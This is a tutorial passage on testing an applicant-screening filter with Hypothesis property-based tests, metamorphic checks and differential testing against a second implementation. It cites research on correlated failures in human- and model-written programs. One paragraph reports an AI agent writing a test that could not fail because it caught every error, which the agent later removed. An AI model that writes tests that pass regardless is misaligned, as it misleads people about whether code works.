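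A program that joins tables, removes duplicates, checks eligibility and picks the highest scores can run these four steps in 24 orders. The tester can test the six pairs of steps instead of every order. For each pair, the tester looks for a few records whose outcomes would change if the two steps swapped places, as with applicants A to D, and works out the expected outcomes from the specification.

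## Using property-based testing tools

So far, the tester has chosen each record to catch a particular kind of mistake. *Property-based testing* leaves most of that choice to a tool. The tester writes a *property*, a rule that must hold for all valid inputs, and describes what a valid input looks like. The tool then generates inputs and searches for one that breaks the rule. For example, one property of the grant filter is "everyone admitted is at least 18 on the closing date", and the test fails if the tool finds even one applicant who is admitted but is 17 on that date.

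According to *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), QuickCheck made property-based testing popular. Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck in 2000 for the language Haskell. Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python, so it can run the grant filter directly.

### A test for the grant filter

A Hypothesis test consists mainly of a *strategy*, which describes the values to generate, and a function that checks the property for each value. Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference* gives the example of a strategy for non-empty lists of whole numbers. Testers can combine small strategies into larger ones, such as a strategy for a complete applicant record.

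The test below compares the filter with the decision table. Its helper, `run_filter`, puts the records in a pandas table, runs the filter's three lines and returns "admit" or "reject" for each record.

```python
from datetime import date
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

records = st.fixed_dictionaries({
    "dob": st.dates(date(1940, 1, 1), date(2012, 12, 31)),
    "district": st.sampled_from(["Yes", "No"]),
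    "years": st.integers(0, 400).map(lambda n: n / 10),
    "degree": st.sampled_from(
        ["Secondary school", "Bachelor", "Master", "Doctorate"]),
    "gap_months": st.just(0),
})

def expected(r):
    if r["dob"] > date(2008, 9, 1):
        return "reject"                      # row 2
    if r["district"] == "No":
        return "reject"                      # row 3
    if r["years"] < 2:
        return "reject"                      # row 4
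    if r["years"] < 5 and r["degree"] == "Secondary school":
        return "reject"                      # row 5
    return "admit"                           # rows 6 and 7

@given(records)
def test_agrees_with_table(r):
    assert run_filter([r]) == [expected(r)]
```

The `records` strategy generates a date of birth, picks a listed answer each for the district and the degree, and divides a whole number from 0 to 400 by 10 to get years of experience. Every field has a value, so the test doesn't need row 1 of the table, which covers blanks. `expected` contains the other rows, written without looking at the filter. `@given` makes Hypothesis run the last function on many records from the strategy, and `assert` makes the test fail if the two outcomes differ.

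By default, Hypothesis tries 100 valid records. The tester can change this number with the `max_examples` setting. A sample report in an older version of the Hypothesis documentation, for a test with default settings, shows 100 passing examples and 12 that the tool discarded.

### Shrinking a failure

This test fails almost immediately, because D5 admits anyone with 5 years of experience and about half of the generated applicants live outside the district. The first failing record might describe someone born on 17 May 1973 with a master's degree and 23.4 years of experience. Most of those details are irrelevant, and a reader can't tell which ones caused the failure.

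Hypothesis therefore *shrinks* the record. It tries simpler values and keeps a change only if the test still fails. Smaller numbers count as simpler, as do earlier items in a list and dates closer to 1 January 2000. The attempts could go like this:

| Change | Date of birth | In district | Years | Degree | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 17 May 1973 | No | 23.4 | Master | fails |
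| Simpler date | 1 January 2000 | No | 23.4 | Master | fails, so keep |
| Move into the district | 1 January 2000 | Yes | 23.4 | Master | passes, so undo |
| Remove all experience | 1 January 2000 | No | 0.0 | Master | passes, so undo |
| Reduce experience | 1 January 2000 | No | 5.0 | Master | fails, so keep |
| Reduce it further | 1 January 2000 | No | 4.9 | Master | passes, so undo |
| Simpler degree | 1 January 2000 | No | 5.0 | Secondary school | fails, so keep |

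The resulting report looks roughly like this:

```
AssertionError: assert ['admit'] == ['reject']
Falsifying example: test_agrees_with_table(
    r={
        'dob': datetime.date(2000, 1, 1),  # or any other generated value
        'district': 'No',
        'years': 5.0,
        'degree': 'Secondary school',  # or any other generated value
        'gap_months': 0,
    },
)
```

The filter admitted an applicant whom the table rejects. The comments mark the fields that Hypothesis could vary without making the test pass. According to Hypothesis' *Changelog*, these comments have covered individual fields of a record like this one since January 2026. The district and the experience are unmarked, which leaves them as possible causes. The experience value of 5.0 suggests that the fault is in the code's `years >= 5` condition.

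According to its website, Hypothesis reports the simplest possible failing example, but in practice it stops when none of its simplifications still makes the test fail. A run that starts from a 17-year-old in the district could end with a different applicant. The test also shows only one example for all failures of this kind, because they occur at the same line of the test. The tester has to repair D5 and rerun the test before D1 or D2 can appear.

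QuickCheck generally shrinks each type of data with a separate function. Hypothesis instead records the basic choices used to build a value, such as the number between 0 and 400, then simplifies those choices and rebuilds the value. A shrunk applicant is therefore always one that the strategy could have generated, so it never has 2.03 years of experience or an unlisted degree.

Hypothesis saves the failing record in a folder called `.hypothesis` and tries it first on the next run, so the tester can quickly check whether a repair worked. This storage is temporary. A format change in January 2025 made older saved failures unusable, and since April 2026 Hypothesis has by default kept the folder out of Git, the system many programmers use to share code. A colleague who downloads the project won't receive the saved failures, so the recommendation in the changelog is to write important ones into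 the test.

### Properties that need no expected outcome

Some useful properties compare two runs of the filter, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct outcome of either. Testers call these *metamorphic* properties. For the grant, more experience should never turn an admission into a rejection:

```python
@given(records, st.integers(1, 100))
def test_more_experience_never_hurts(r, extra):
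    more = {**r, "years": r["years"] + extra / 10}
    if run_filter([r]) == ["admit"]:
        assert run_filter([more]) == ["admit"]
```

This test copies each applicant and adds up to 10 years of experience to the copy. The property follows from the specification because both experience conditions say "at least". The property would be wrong for an early-career grant with an upper limit on experience.

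Here are some other properties and how the grant filter does on them with complete records:

| Property | Executed filter | Example of a mistake that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome agrees with the decision table | fails | a wrong threshold |
| More experience never turns an admission into a rejection | holds | comparing experience as text, which puts "10" before "5" |
| The order of the rows doesn't matter | holds | filling a blank with the value from the row above |
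| An applicant gets the same outcome alone and in a full table | holds | a blank in one row that changes everyone's degree code from "3" to "3.0" |
| Every applicant appears exactly once in the results | holds | joining two tables and losing applicants without a match |

The filter departs from the stated criteria in six ways, and only the first property exposes any of them. The other properties catch faults in how a program handles the table, but a filter can treat everyone consistently and still apply the wrong criteria. These properties are most useful alongside the comparison with the decision table, or when the correct selection is hard to work out, such as a ranking by a complicated score.

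### Aiming at the thresholds

After the tester adds the missing brackets to repair D5, the comparison may pass even though D1 and D2 remain. Suppose the strategy draws years of experience evenly from the 401 values between 0.0 and 40.0. The chance that at least one of 100 records has exactly 2.0 years is

1 − (400/401)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

One record with 2.0 years, chosen by hand, reaches the threshold every time.

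The chance of exposing D2 is even lower, because the applicant must meet all the other conditions too. In the strategy above, about 94% of applicants are adults, half live in the district and three-quarters have a degree, which reduces the chance to about 8% per run. For D1, the applicant must have been born on one of four days out of more than 26,000, so a run of 100 records has a 0.7% chance of exposing it. Even a run of 2,000 records would expose it only 13% of the time.

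Hypothesis favours some values that often cause trouble, but these are rarely the thresholds in a specification. According to its source code, it is more likely to draw whole numbers at or near the ends of the declared range. In the grant strategy, the ends are 0 and 40 years, where the outcome doesn't change.

Hypothesis also has a built-in list of awkward constants. According to its source code, it tries one in 5% of draws for whole numbers and 15% for decimals. The whole numbers on the list all have an absolute value of at least 50,000, so none is a plausible age. The decimals include 1.9 and 2.00001, but not 2.0.

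Since April 2025, Hypothesis has also looked for constants in the program's own source code and sometimes used them as inputs. This could help with a filter that contains an unusual number, but it wouldn't reliably find D2. The code contains the whole number 2, but the strategy draws experience in tenths of a year, so an applicant generated from that constant would have 0.2 years of experience. Drawing decimals directly wouldn't help, because Hypothesis only uses a constant for inputs of the same type. If the programmer forgot a condition altogether, the code would have no constant for that condition.

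The tester can instead add boundary records with `@example`. Hypothesis runs these every time, alongside the records it generates.

```python
from hypothesis import example

@given(records)
@example({"dob": date(1990, 3, 14), "district": "Yes", "years": 2.0,
          "degree": "Bachelor", "gap_months": 0})
@example({"dob": date(2008, 9, 2), "district": "Yes", "years": 4.0,
          "degree": "Bachelor", "gap_months": 0})
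def test_agrees_with_table(r):
    assert run_filter([r]) == [expected(r)]
```

The first example exposes D2 and the second exposes D1. If several examples fail with the same error, recent versions of Hypothesis by default show only the simplest one and the number of others. A tester who wants to list every departure should therefore turn on `verbose` output.

Explicit examples cover the combinations that the tester thought of. To try boundary values in many other combinations, the tester can give them more weight in the strategy. The Hypothesis documentation distinguishes between a strategy's *domain*, the values it can generate, and its *distribution*, how often it generates each one. Some other libraries have a setting for relative frequency. In Hypothesis, the tester can get a similar effect by combining two strategies with `|`, which here means "generate a value from either":

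```python
years = (st.sampled_from([1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1])
         | st.integers(0, 400).map(lambda n: n / 10))
```

If Hypothesis uses each strategy half the time, 2.0 appears in about 8% of records instead of 0.25%. With the other fields unchanged, the chance of exposing D2 in 100 records rises from 8% to 95%. Drawing half the birth dates from within a week of 1 September 2008 raises the chance of exposing D1 from under 1% to over 99%.

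The strategy should keep the full range as well as the boundary values. A list of six values would miss a filter that rejects everyone with more than 30 years of experience, for example because an earlier line treats such high figures as typing errors.

### Why a property may pass too easily

A property-based test can pass because it never ran on the relevant records. One common cause is that the tester discarded them with `assume()` in the test or `.filter()` in the strategy, which testers use to skip inputs that don't make sense. For example, a tester who isn't sure whether exactly 2 years is enough might add `assume(r["years"] != 2)` until the officer replies. The test will then never expose D2, but the report will still show 100 passing examples. A tester who adds blanks to the strategy may also find that `expected` stops with an error when it compares a missing value with 2. Skipping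 records with blanks removes the error but hides D3. The right fix is to add row 1 of the decision table to `expected`.

Hypothesis warns the tester when a test discards a large share of its inputs, but skipping one value in 401 doesn't trigger the warning, and testers can turn it off. One test in a report from PyPy, another implementation of Python, had the warning disabled and was meant to try 500 examples. Hypothesis stopped it for being too slow after it produced 7 valid examples and discarded 186 in about a second.

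Until January 2026, Hypothesis stopped after ten attempts for each example requested. It now continues until there is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs would be valid. This helps tests with unusual inputs finish, but a strategy that generates only valid inputs leaves none to discard. The Hypothesis documentation shows how to generate two numbers in increasing order by using the first as the minimum for the second. A tester could generate a job's start and end dates the same way, so that no job ends before it begins.

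A strategy can also be too narrow from the start. The one above generates no blanks, so it can't expose D3. It uses only four tidy degree names, so it can't expose D4. It also sets every gap in the work history to 0, so it can't show what the filter's third line does.

To include blanks, the tester can add `st.none()` as an alternative in each field. Different wordings are harder to cover. Hypothesis can generate random text with `st.text()`, and since March 2025 it has sometimes included strings that often cause bugs, such as "None" and "FALSE". The string "None" helps test how a program reads blanks from a file. But random text will almost never be "BSc", so the tester still needs the list of category edges and the real values found in the column.

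The third cause is a property that repeats the filter's code. If `expected` contains the filter's own `years > 2` or calls its age calculation, any mistake in that code will appear in both, and the test will miss it however many records Hypothesis generates.

### Use in real projects

In April 2026, Liam DeVoe, one of the developers of Hypothesis, released the Hypothesis Corpus, a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories. It contains each test's source code and settings, and data from running it, such as which inputs passed, failed or were discarded. On average, each test covered about 30 lines of its project's own code, but some covered whole programs. Testing an entire screening process, from reading the file to producing the list of people admitted, is therefore unusual but not unheard of.

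DeVoe also found that more complex inputs took longer to generate, but not much longer to test. He didn't know why and planned to investigate. If this also applies to screening code, giving each generated applicant more fields should add little to the testing time.

Similar tools exist for other languages. The dataset in *Property-Based Testing in the Wild!*, by Zhao, Toth and colleagues, includes projects that use jqwik for Java, and proptest and quickcheck for Rust. According to its documentation, jqwik lets the tester set the value towards which a number shrinks. A tester could choose the threshold, so that a failure shrinks towards 2 years instead of 0.

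The test and the filter can use different languages. If the filter is an SQL query, a Python test can write the generated applicants to a database, run the query and read the results. This is slower, but it tests the filter with the data types it uses, which matters for blanks and dates.

### Letting an agent find the properties

Writing properties takes time and some knowledge of what the code should do. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that writes them without a person choosing the rules. It reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent assesses whether the code or the test is at fault, and it writes a bug report if it concludes that the code is.

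The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, and was run on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports and cost $5,474 in total. Two of the researchers independently judged a sample of 50 reports, then discussed their disagreements.

| | Valid bug | Valid and worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 50 reports | 56% | 32% |
| 21 reports with the highest score from the model | 86% | 81% |

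One valid bug was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. The agent tested whether a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values ever returned a negative number. It did, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. In another package, a function that should have split a collection into pieces returned the first piece repeatedly. The agent found this by checking whether the pieces combined to form the original collection.

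Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 for each valid bug. This excludes the time people spent checking the reports and assumes that 56% of all reports were valid. The 56% comes from a sample of only the 80% of reports that the model scored highest, so the share among all reports may be lower. The sample is also small enough that the share among those high-scoring reports could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The two reviewers' initial judgements agreed only modestly, which shows how hard it can be to recognise a bug without knowing what the programmer intended.

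The agent made this kind of mistake with a function that calculates the date of Easter. It tested whether the result was always a Sunday and found years when it wasn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar, whose dates don't match the modern calendar's. The agent had inferred a reasonable rule that the function wasn't meant to follow. Haeri and Ghelichi's testers made a similar error when they invented a requirement for spreadsheet columns.

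An agent can also write a test that can't fail. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes a test that passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent reviewed its work, it noticed this, removed the wrapper and found a real bug. A tester can check for such problems by running the test on a filter that admits everyone and confirming that the test fails.

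An agent like this might find D1 from the three lines of the grant filter alone, because a variable called `age` should contain someone's age. But it would have no reason to question `years > 2`. If the agent that wrote the filter also wrote a summary saying that applicants need "more than 2 years", a property based on that summary would confirm the mistake. Maaz and colleagues told their agent to test only properties stated explicitly in the code or its documentation, which reduces false alarms in a well-documented public library. For screening code, the tester should instead have the agent take properties from the decision table and the officer's answers.

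## Running the filter against a second implementation

The `expected` function in the property-based test was a small second implementation of the grant specification. Differential testing makes the same comparison for longer filters and larger sets of records. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how McKeeman's team at the computer maker DIGITAL used it on compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. The team generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers. They kept the programs on which a compiler crashed, ran forever or gave a different result from the others.

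McKeeman's team found that random characters made poor tests, because the compiler usually reported an error at its first checks. Programs built from a partly written model worked better. For a screening filter, the equivalent is a qualifying applicant's record with a few random changes. McKeeman also suggests turning a customer's bug report into a template for many similar tests. A grant programme could do the same with a rejected applicant's complaint.

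### Capturing the code and sending records through it

The tester first needs the code that produced the list of admitted applicants. An agent often tries several versions, and the one in its final message may not be the one that produced the list, so the session log is a better source. The tester should copy the lines that load and clean the table as well as the filter. Running this code on the original applications should give exactly the list the agent delivered. If it doesn't, the tester has the wrong version or is missing a step. The tester also saves the library versions, which `pandas.show_versions()` prints, and the column types just before the filter's first line, which are in `df.dtypes`.

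Next, the tester writes the synthetic records to a file in the same format as the real applications and lets the captured code load and clean them. pandas infers column types from the values in a file, so synthetic records can produce different types from real ones. Comparing `df.dtypes` for the two runs shows any differences. The test should run on a copy of the system that can't send emails or change the programme's database.

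Each record needs an identifier, because the filter outputs only the people it admitted, and without one the tester can't distinguish a rejected applicant from one who was dropped during cleaning. The tester saves the identifiers from the original file, from the table just before the filter, and from the filter's output. An existing column, such as the application number, is the safest choice. Adding a new column can change the result, because pandas' `drop_duplicates` compares all columns by default. Two otherwise identical rows with different test numbers would no longer count as duplicates.

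The reference implementation should receive the original records, not the cleaned table. If cleaning turns a blank degree into the text "nan", a reference that reads the cleaned table will miss the blank just as the filter does.

### From disagreements to causes

Suppose a colleague has written a reference implementation from the specification and the officer's answers. The tester sends 49 records through both programs. They include the 24 combinations, 3 levels of experience around 2 years, 6 birth dates around the age limit, 6 blanks and 9 degree wordings from the earlier tests. The last record is a qualified applicant who wrote "yes" for the district instead of "Yes".

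```python
both = (sent[["app_no"]]
        .merge(executed, on="app_no", how="left")
        .merge(reference, on="app_no", how="left")
        .fillna("no result"))
differ = both[both["filter"] != both["second"]]
print(differ.groupby(["filter", "second"]).size())
```

`sent` contains all 49 records, and `executed` and `reference` contain the outcomes from the two programs. The code keeps every record that went in and writes "no result" where a program returned nothing. It finds 22 disagreements:

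```
filter  second
admit   refer      2
        reject    10
reject  admit      5
        refer      5
```

Each of these groups can contain several causes. To separate them, the tester shrinks each record, as Hypothesis does with a failing example. McKeeman's team automated the shrinking of programs with 23 kinds of simplification. It typically reduced a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. A grant record has so few fields that a handful of runs is enough.

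| Records | Filter | Reference | What the records have in common | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | admit | reject | 6 years' experience, but under 18 or outside the district | filter (D5) |
| 4 | admit | reject | eighteenth birthday 1 to 4 days after the closing date | filter (D1) |
| 1 | reject | admit | exactly 2 years' experience | filter (D2) |
| 3 | reject | admit | "bachelor", "BSc", or "Bachelor" with a space after it | filter (D4) |
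| 5 | reject or admit | refer | a blank in a required field | filter (D3) |
| 1 | admit | refer | a blank in `gap_months` | reference |
| 1 | reject | refer | "not known" in the degree field | specification |
| 1 | reject | admit | "yes" in the district field | test record |

The colleague's program refers an applicant if any field is blank, but rule 5 covers only the fields needed for rules 1 to 4. Mistakes in the second program are common. When McKeeman's team tested DIGITAL's compilers, most of the bugs they found were in the compilers they used for comparison.

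Two programs can also disagree when neither is faulty, because the C standard and the grant specification both leave some results open. The grant specification leaves open whether "not known" counts as a missing answer, so the officer has to decide. The record with a lowercase "yes" is unrealistic, because the application form offers only "Yes" and "No". The tester can remove it, as McKeeman's team did with generated programs that broke the rules of C.

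The two programs agreed on the other 27 records, but three of those outcomes are wrong. Both rejected the applicants who wrote "Batchelor", "B" and "Bachelor; Master", because the colleague's list of degrees doesn't contain those wordings either. Even 49 correct agreements would not prove that the programs always behave alike. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable, so no method can do it for every pair of programs.

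### Where the second verdict can come from

A separately written program can give a second decision on each record. A person can also work out the decisions by hand, or a language model can judge the records or review the code.

| Source | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A person with the decision table | perhaps 20 seconds per record | slips in long lists |
| A separately written program | some time to write, then almost nothing per record | the same misreading or shortcut as in the filter |
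| A model that judges each record | one request per record | wrong date calculations, or different answers to the same question |
| A model that compares the code with the text | one request for the whole filter | reports of faults in correct code |

A person who takes 20 seconds per record needs about 16 minutes to judge 49 records and nearly 28 hours to judge 5,000. Hand-set answers are therefore practical for boundary records, while a second program is better for large generated sets. A model that judges records one at a time can handle free text that a program can't, such as a note describing a foreign degree. The tester can estimate the model's error rate by including records with hand-set answers.

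Asking a model whether the code meets the specification takes the least effort, but the answer is unreliable. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave models code from widely used benchmarks and asked whether it met the written requirements. The models frequently misclassified correct code as defective or as failing to meet the requirements.

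In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), LLMs made wrong judgements more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a proposed correction. One plausible reason is that asking for a correction suggests there is something to correct. This matters for screening because a programme officer would want an explanation, and a detailed but mistaken one could lead someone to change a condition that was already correct.

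Testers can still use an error reported by a model as an idea for a test. If the reported error is that the filter admits people from outside the district, the tester can run the filter on an applicant who lives outside the district and has 6 years' experience. The filter admits this applicant, which confirms the error.

### Independent programs that fail together

Two people who work separately may still make the same mistake, and differential testing will then miss it. The best-known evidence comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which several programs written from one specification run side by side and the majority result is used. Its supporters also argued that testers could run two such programs on many inputs and assume the output was correct whenever the programs agreed.

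Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption behind this method, that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

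The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all the others gave the right result on more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, with failure rates *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, the probability that two or more failed on the same test would have been

*P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁,

where *P*₀ is the probability that none failed, the product of all the (1 − *pᵢ*), and *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one did. Their failure rates imply fewer than 130 shared failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many, including two tests on which eight programs failed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

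Some of these failures had ordinary causes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

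The number of mistakes a comparison exposes depends on which two programs are paired. One of the California programs failed on 97 inputs, and one of the Virginia programs also failed on 94 of them. If the first were a screening filter and the second its reference, and both could only admit or reject, they would give the same wrong answer on those 94 inputs, and the comparison would expose only 3 of the 97 mistakes. Another Virginia program failed on none of the 97 inputs, so it would have exposed every mistake. In the grant example, if a colleague's version had also divided the age in days by 365, the comparison would have missed all four D1 records.

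Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one fairly small problem and might not apply to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Coding agents have since produced a similar result on the same problem. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) requested 69 programs from different combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Forty-eight passed the 200 initial tests. In the main run of a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance.

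Using a different agent system often didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them. Another shared failure came from an ambiguous rule about angles, which is a good reason to settle the officer's questions before anyone writes a reference implementation.

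### Making the second program less like the first

A second program from a different model is better than another from the same model, but it is still not independent of the first. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt. They kept programs that passed three basic tests and counted how often two programs failed the same further tests. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, chance would give an average of *F*₁*F*₂/*T* shared failures. For two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests, the average would be 0.8.

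On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases. Shared mistakes are therefore a particular concern on edge cases, where a tester most needs the second program to be right.

Nogueira and colleagues also simulated majority votes among three programs and compared the gain in reliability with the gain that voting would have given if the programs had failed independently. The table shows what share of that gain voting achieved.

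| What the programs had in common or varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Type of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most. Changing the prompt made little difference, so asking the same agent to "try a completely different approach" is a weak way to get a reference implementation. No combination of versions was more reliable than the strongest model alone. The study didn't include the largest models of its time, so these percentages may not hold for them.

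Pairing a person's program with a model's may work better. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs that 14 models wrote for three mathematical tasks with old human submissions to a programming website. They measured how much less often both programs in a pair failed the same test than a single program failed. This measure suits differential testing because a comparison can miss a mistake when both programs fail the same test.

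| Task | Failure rate of a single program | Two by people | Two by models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest number sequence in a range | 1 in 10,000 | 168 times less often | 3,345 times | 6,342 times |
| Whether a number divides a factorial | 1 in 100,000 | 212 times less often | 119 times | 407 times |

Mixed pairs had the fewest shared failures in almost all comparisons. In part of the first task, they failed together even less often than independent programs would have, because the models tended to succeed where people failed. On the third task, however, pairs of human programs did better than pairs of model programs at the lowest failure rates, possibly because the models had trouble with the required output format. The large ratios also need caution because most programs in these highly reliable groups never failed, so a few faulty ones determined the result.

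If an agent wrote the grant filter, a colleague could write the reference implementation. If nobody can, the next best choice is a model from another company, which should see only the specification and the officer's answers. In either case, the tester should check both programs against outcomes decided by hand for the boundary records, even where the programs agree. This would take a few minutes and catch the three degree wordings that were wrongly rejected.

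Extra programs can still help even when they share failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority result from every possible group of three among their 48 programs, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131.

### Systems that look for disagreements

Two systems from 2026 use differences between programs to choose the best of several attempts by a model. A tester can use their methods to find informative records.

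*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffCodeGen, which generates several programs from one request. It then applies *coverage-guided fuzzing* to one of them, randomly changing inputs and keeping those that make the program run code that earlier inputs didn't reach. DiffCodeGen runs all the programs on these inputs, divides the programs into two groups by behaviour and picks the most typical one from the larger group. It needs no further requests to a model after generating the programs, and it used about 4% as many input tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) as earlier methods.

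A fuzzer would get little information from the grant filter, because every record runs through the same three lines whatever its values. A reference implementation in plain Python, with a separate `if` statement for each rule, has branches for the fuzzer to explore. The tester can run the fuzzer on the reference, then run both programs on the records it generates.

Choosing the larger group is riskier because it assumes that most of the programs are right, and they may share a misreading. If seven of ten programs treat "at least 2 years" as "more than 2 years", DiffCodeGen will probably choose one of the seven. TiCoder also looks for inputs on which programs disagree, but it avoids this problem by asking the user which result is correct.

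*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) generates both programs and tests, and treats both as possibly wrong. It gives each program and test a probability of being correct, then updates these probabilities after running every program on every test. It also looks for inputs on which programs that passed the same tests behave differently. It assumes that one to three examples from the original problem are correct, and treats any program that fails one as wrong.

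The effect of passing a test depends on how trustworthy that test is. Let *b* be the probability that the test is right, α the chance that a correct program passes a wrong test, β the chance that an incorrect program passes a right test, and γ the chance that an incorrect program passes a wrong test. With updates at full strength, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by

(*b* + α(1 − *b*)) / (β*b* + γ(1 − *b*)).

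Suppose α is 0.1, β and γ are both 0.3, and a program starts with a 20% chance of being correct. Passing a test that has a 90% chance of being correct raises the program's chance to 43%. Passing a test that has only a 20% chance of being correct lowers it from 20% to 19%.

On recent problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, BACE beat a leading system that doesn't generate tests by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. By the same reasoning, agreement with a reference implementation is good evidence that the filter follows its criteria if the reference has passed the hand-set boundary records, and much weaker evidence if the reference is unchecked.

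### A test report that someone else can repeat

McKeeman's system wrote a small script for each disagreement. The script contained the test input, printed the compiler version, settings, platform and time, and reran the test. Ron and colleagues recorded each program's agent, model and language and saved every input that caused a failure. A report on a screening filter needs similar details.

| Part of the report | Contents for the grant filter |
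|---|---|
| Specification | the text, the seven rules, and the officer's answers with their dates |
| Executed filter | all the code from loading the file to the final list, and where the tester found it |
| Environment | versions of Python and pandas, time zone, and column types in the real and test runs |
| Reference implementation | its code, who or which model wrote it, and what they had seen |
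| Records | the original file with all 49 applicants and their application numbers |
| Expected outcomes | each hand-set answer, with the row of the decision table that supports it |
| Results | both programs' outcomes for every record, including agreements and missing results |
| Decisions | the cause of each of the 22 disagreements, who decided it and why |
| Instructions | one command that runs the whole comparison |

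The file of records should include any that a tool generated. Saving only the tool's random seed (the number it starts from) may not be enough to recreate the records, because a new version of the tool can produce different records from the same seed. The applicants are imaginary, so the tester can share the complete file without revealing anyone's personal data.

Before sending the report, the tester can ask a colleague to run the command on another computer. That run should produce the same 22 disagreements. If it doesn't, the library versions and column types are the first things to compare.

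## Finding criteria the description does not mention

The comparison with a colleague's program exposed D1 to D5, but not the last departure, D6, which is in the filter's third line:

```python
ok &= ~(df.gap_months > 12)
```

This line rejects anyone whose work history has a gap of more than 12 months. The specification doesn't mention gaps, and under rule 7 no other information may change the outcome, so this is an unlisted criterion. The colleague's program has no such condition, so the two programs would have given different results for any qualified applicant with a long gap. But none of the 49 records had one. The gap was 0 in 48 of them and blank in the other, and the filter lets blanks through.

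The tester had no reason to try other values, because all the tests so far came from the specification, which doesn't mention work history. Generating more records wouldn't have helped, because the Hypothesis strategy sets every gap to 0.

The test records include `gap_months` only because the filter stops with an error when the column is missing. A tester can trigger such errors deliberately by removing one column at a time and running the filter. An error shows that the code reads the removed column, but not how the code uses it. For example, the code may read the application number only to copy it into the results.

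### Changing only what should not matter

Another metamorphic test can find an unlisted criterion. The tester takes an applicant whose outcome is clear, changes a field that shouldn't matter, and checks that the outcome stays the same. The example below uses two adults with a bachelor's degree and 4 years of experience, only one of whom lives in the district.

| Gap in months | In district: expected | In district: filter | Outside: expected | Outside: filter |
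|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | admit | admit | reject | reject |
| 12 | admit | admit | reject | reject |
| 13 | admit | reject | reject | reject |
| 24 | admit | reject | reject | reject |

Only the eligible applicant exposes D6. Ineligible applicants can reveal the opposite fault, a hidden exception, such as admitting anyone a board member recommended. The tester needs both kinds of applicant, and preferably one for each row of the decision table, because a hidden condition might apply only to people without a degree, and a hidden exception might waive the residence rule but not the age rule. Their values should be well away from the thresholds, so that D1 and D2 don't affect the results.

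```python
for base in bases:
    for field, values in irrelevant.items():
        for value in values:
            changed = {**base, field: value}
            if run_filter([changed]) != run_filter([base]):
                print(field, value, base)
```

`bases` contains the seven applicants, and `irrelevant` lists the values to try in each field. With 20 fields and 10 values for each, the loop tests 1,400 changed records. It runs them one at a time, because a program that removes duplicates might drop one of two copies of an applicant.

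This test should also include fields that the specification mentions, as long as the change doesn't cross a threshold. The grant's age rule only separates applicants under 18 from those 18 or older, so an applicant born in 1955 should get the same outcome as one born in 1990. An upper age limit would be an unlisted criterion, even though the specification mentions age.

### Choosing the values

The tester can first look in the data for values to test. Suppose the gaps in last year's applications ranged from 0 to 84 months. If the filter admits an eligible applicant with a gap of 0 months and rejects the same applicant with a gap of 84, those two tests are enough to show that gaps affect the decision. The tester can then find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Trying 42, 21, 10, 15, 12 and 13 months shows that rejections begin at 13.

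Testing just the two ends of the range would miss a rule that rejects only gaps of 13 to 24 months. This field has only 85 possible values, so the tester can run them all. For categories, `value_counts` again gives the list of values to try. The tester should also try values somewhat beyond last year's range, since next year's applicants may fall outside it.

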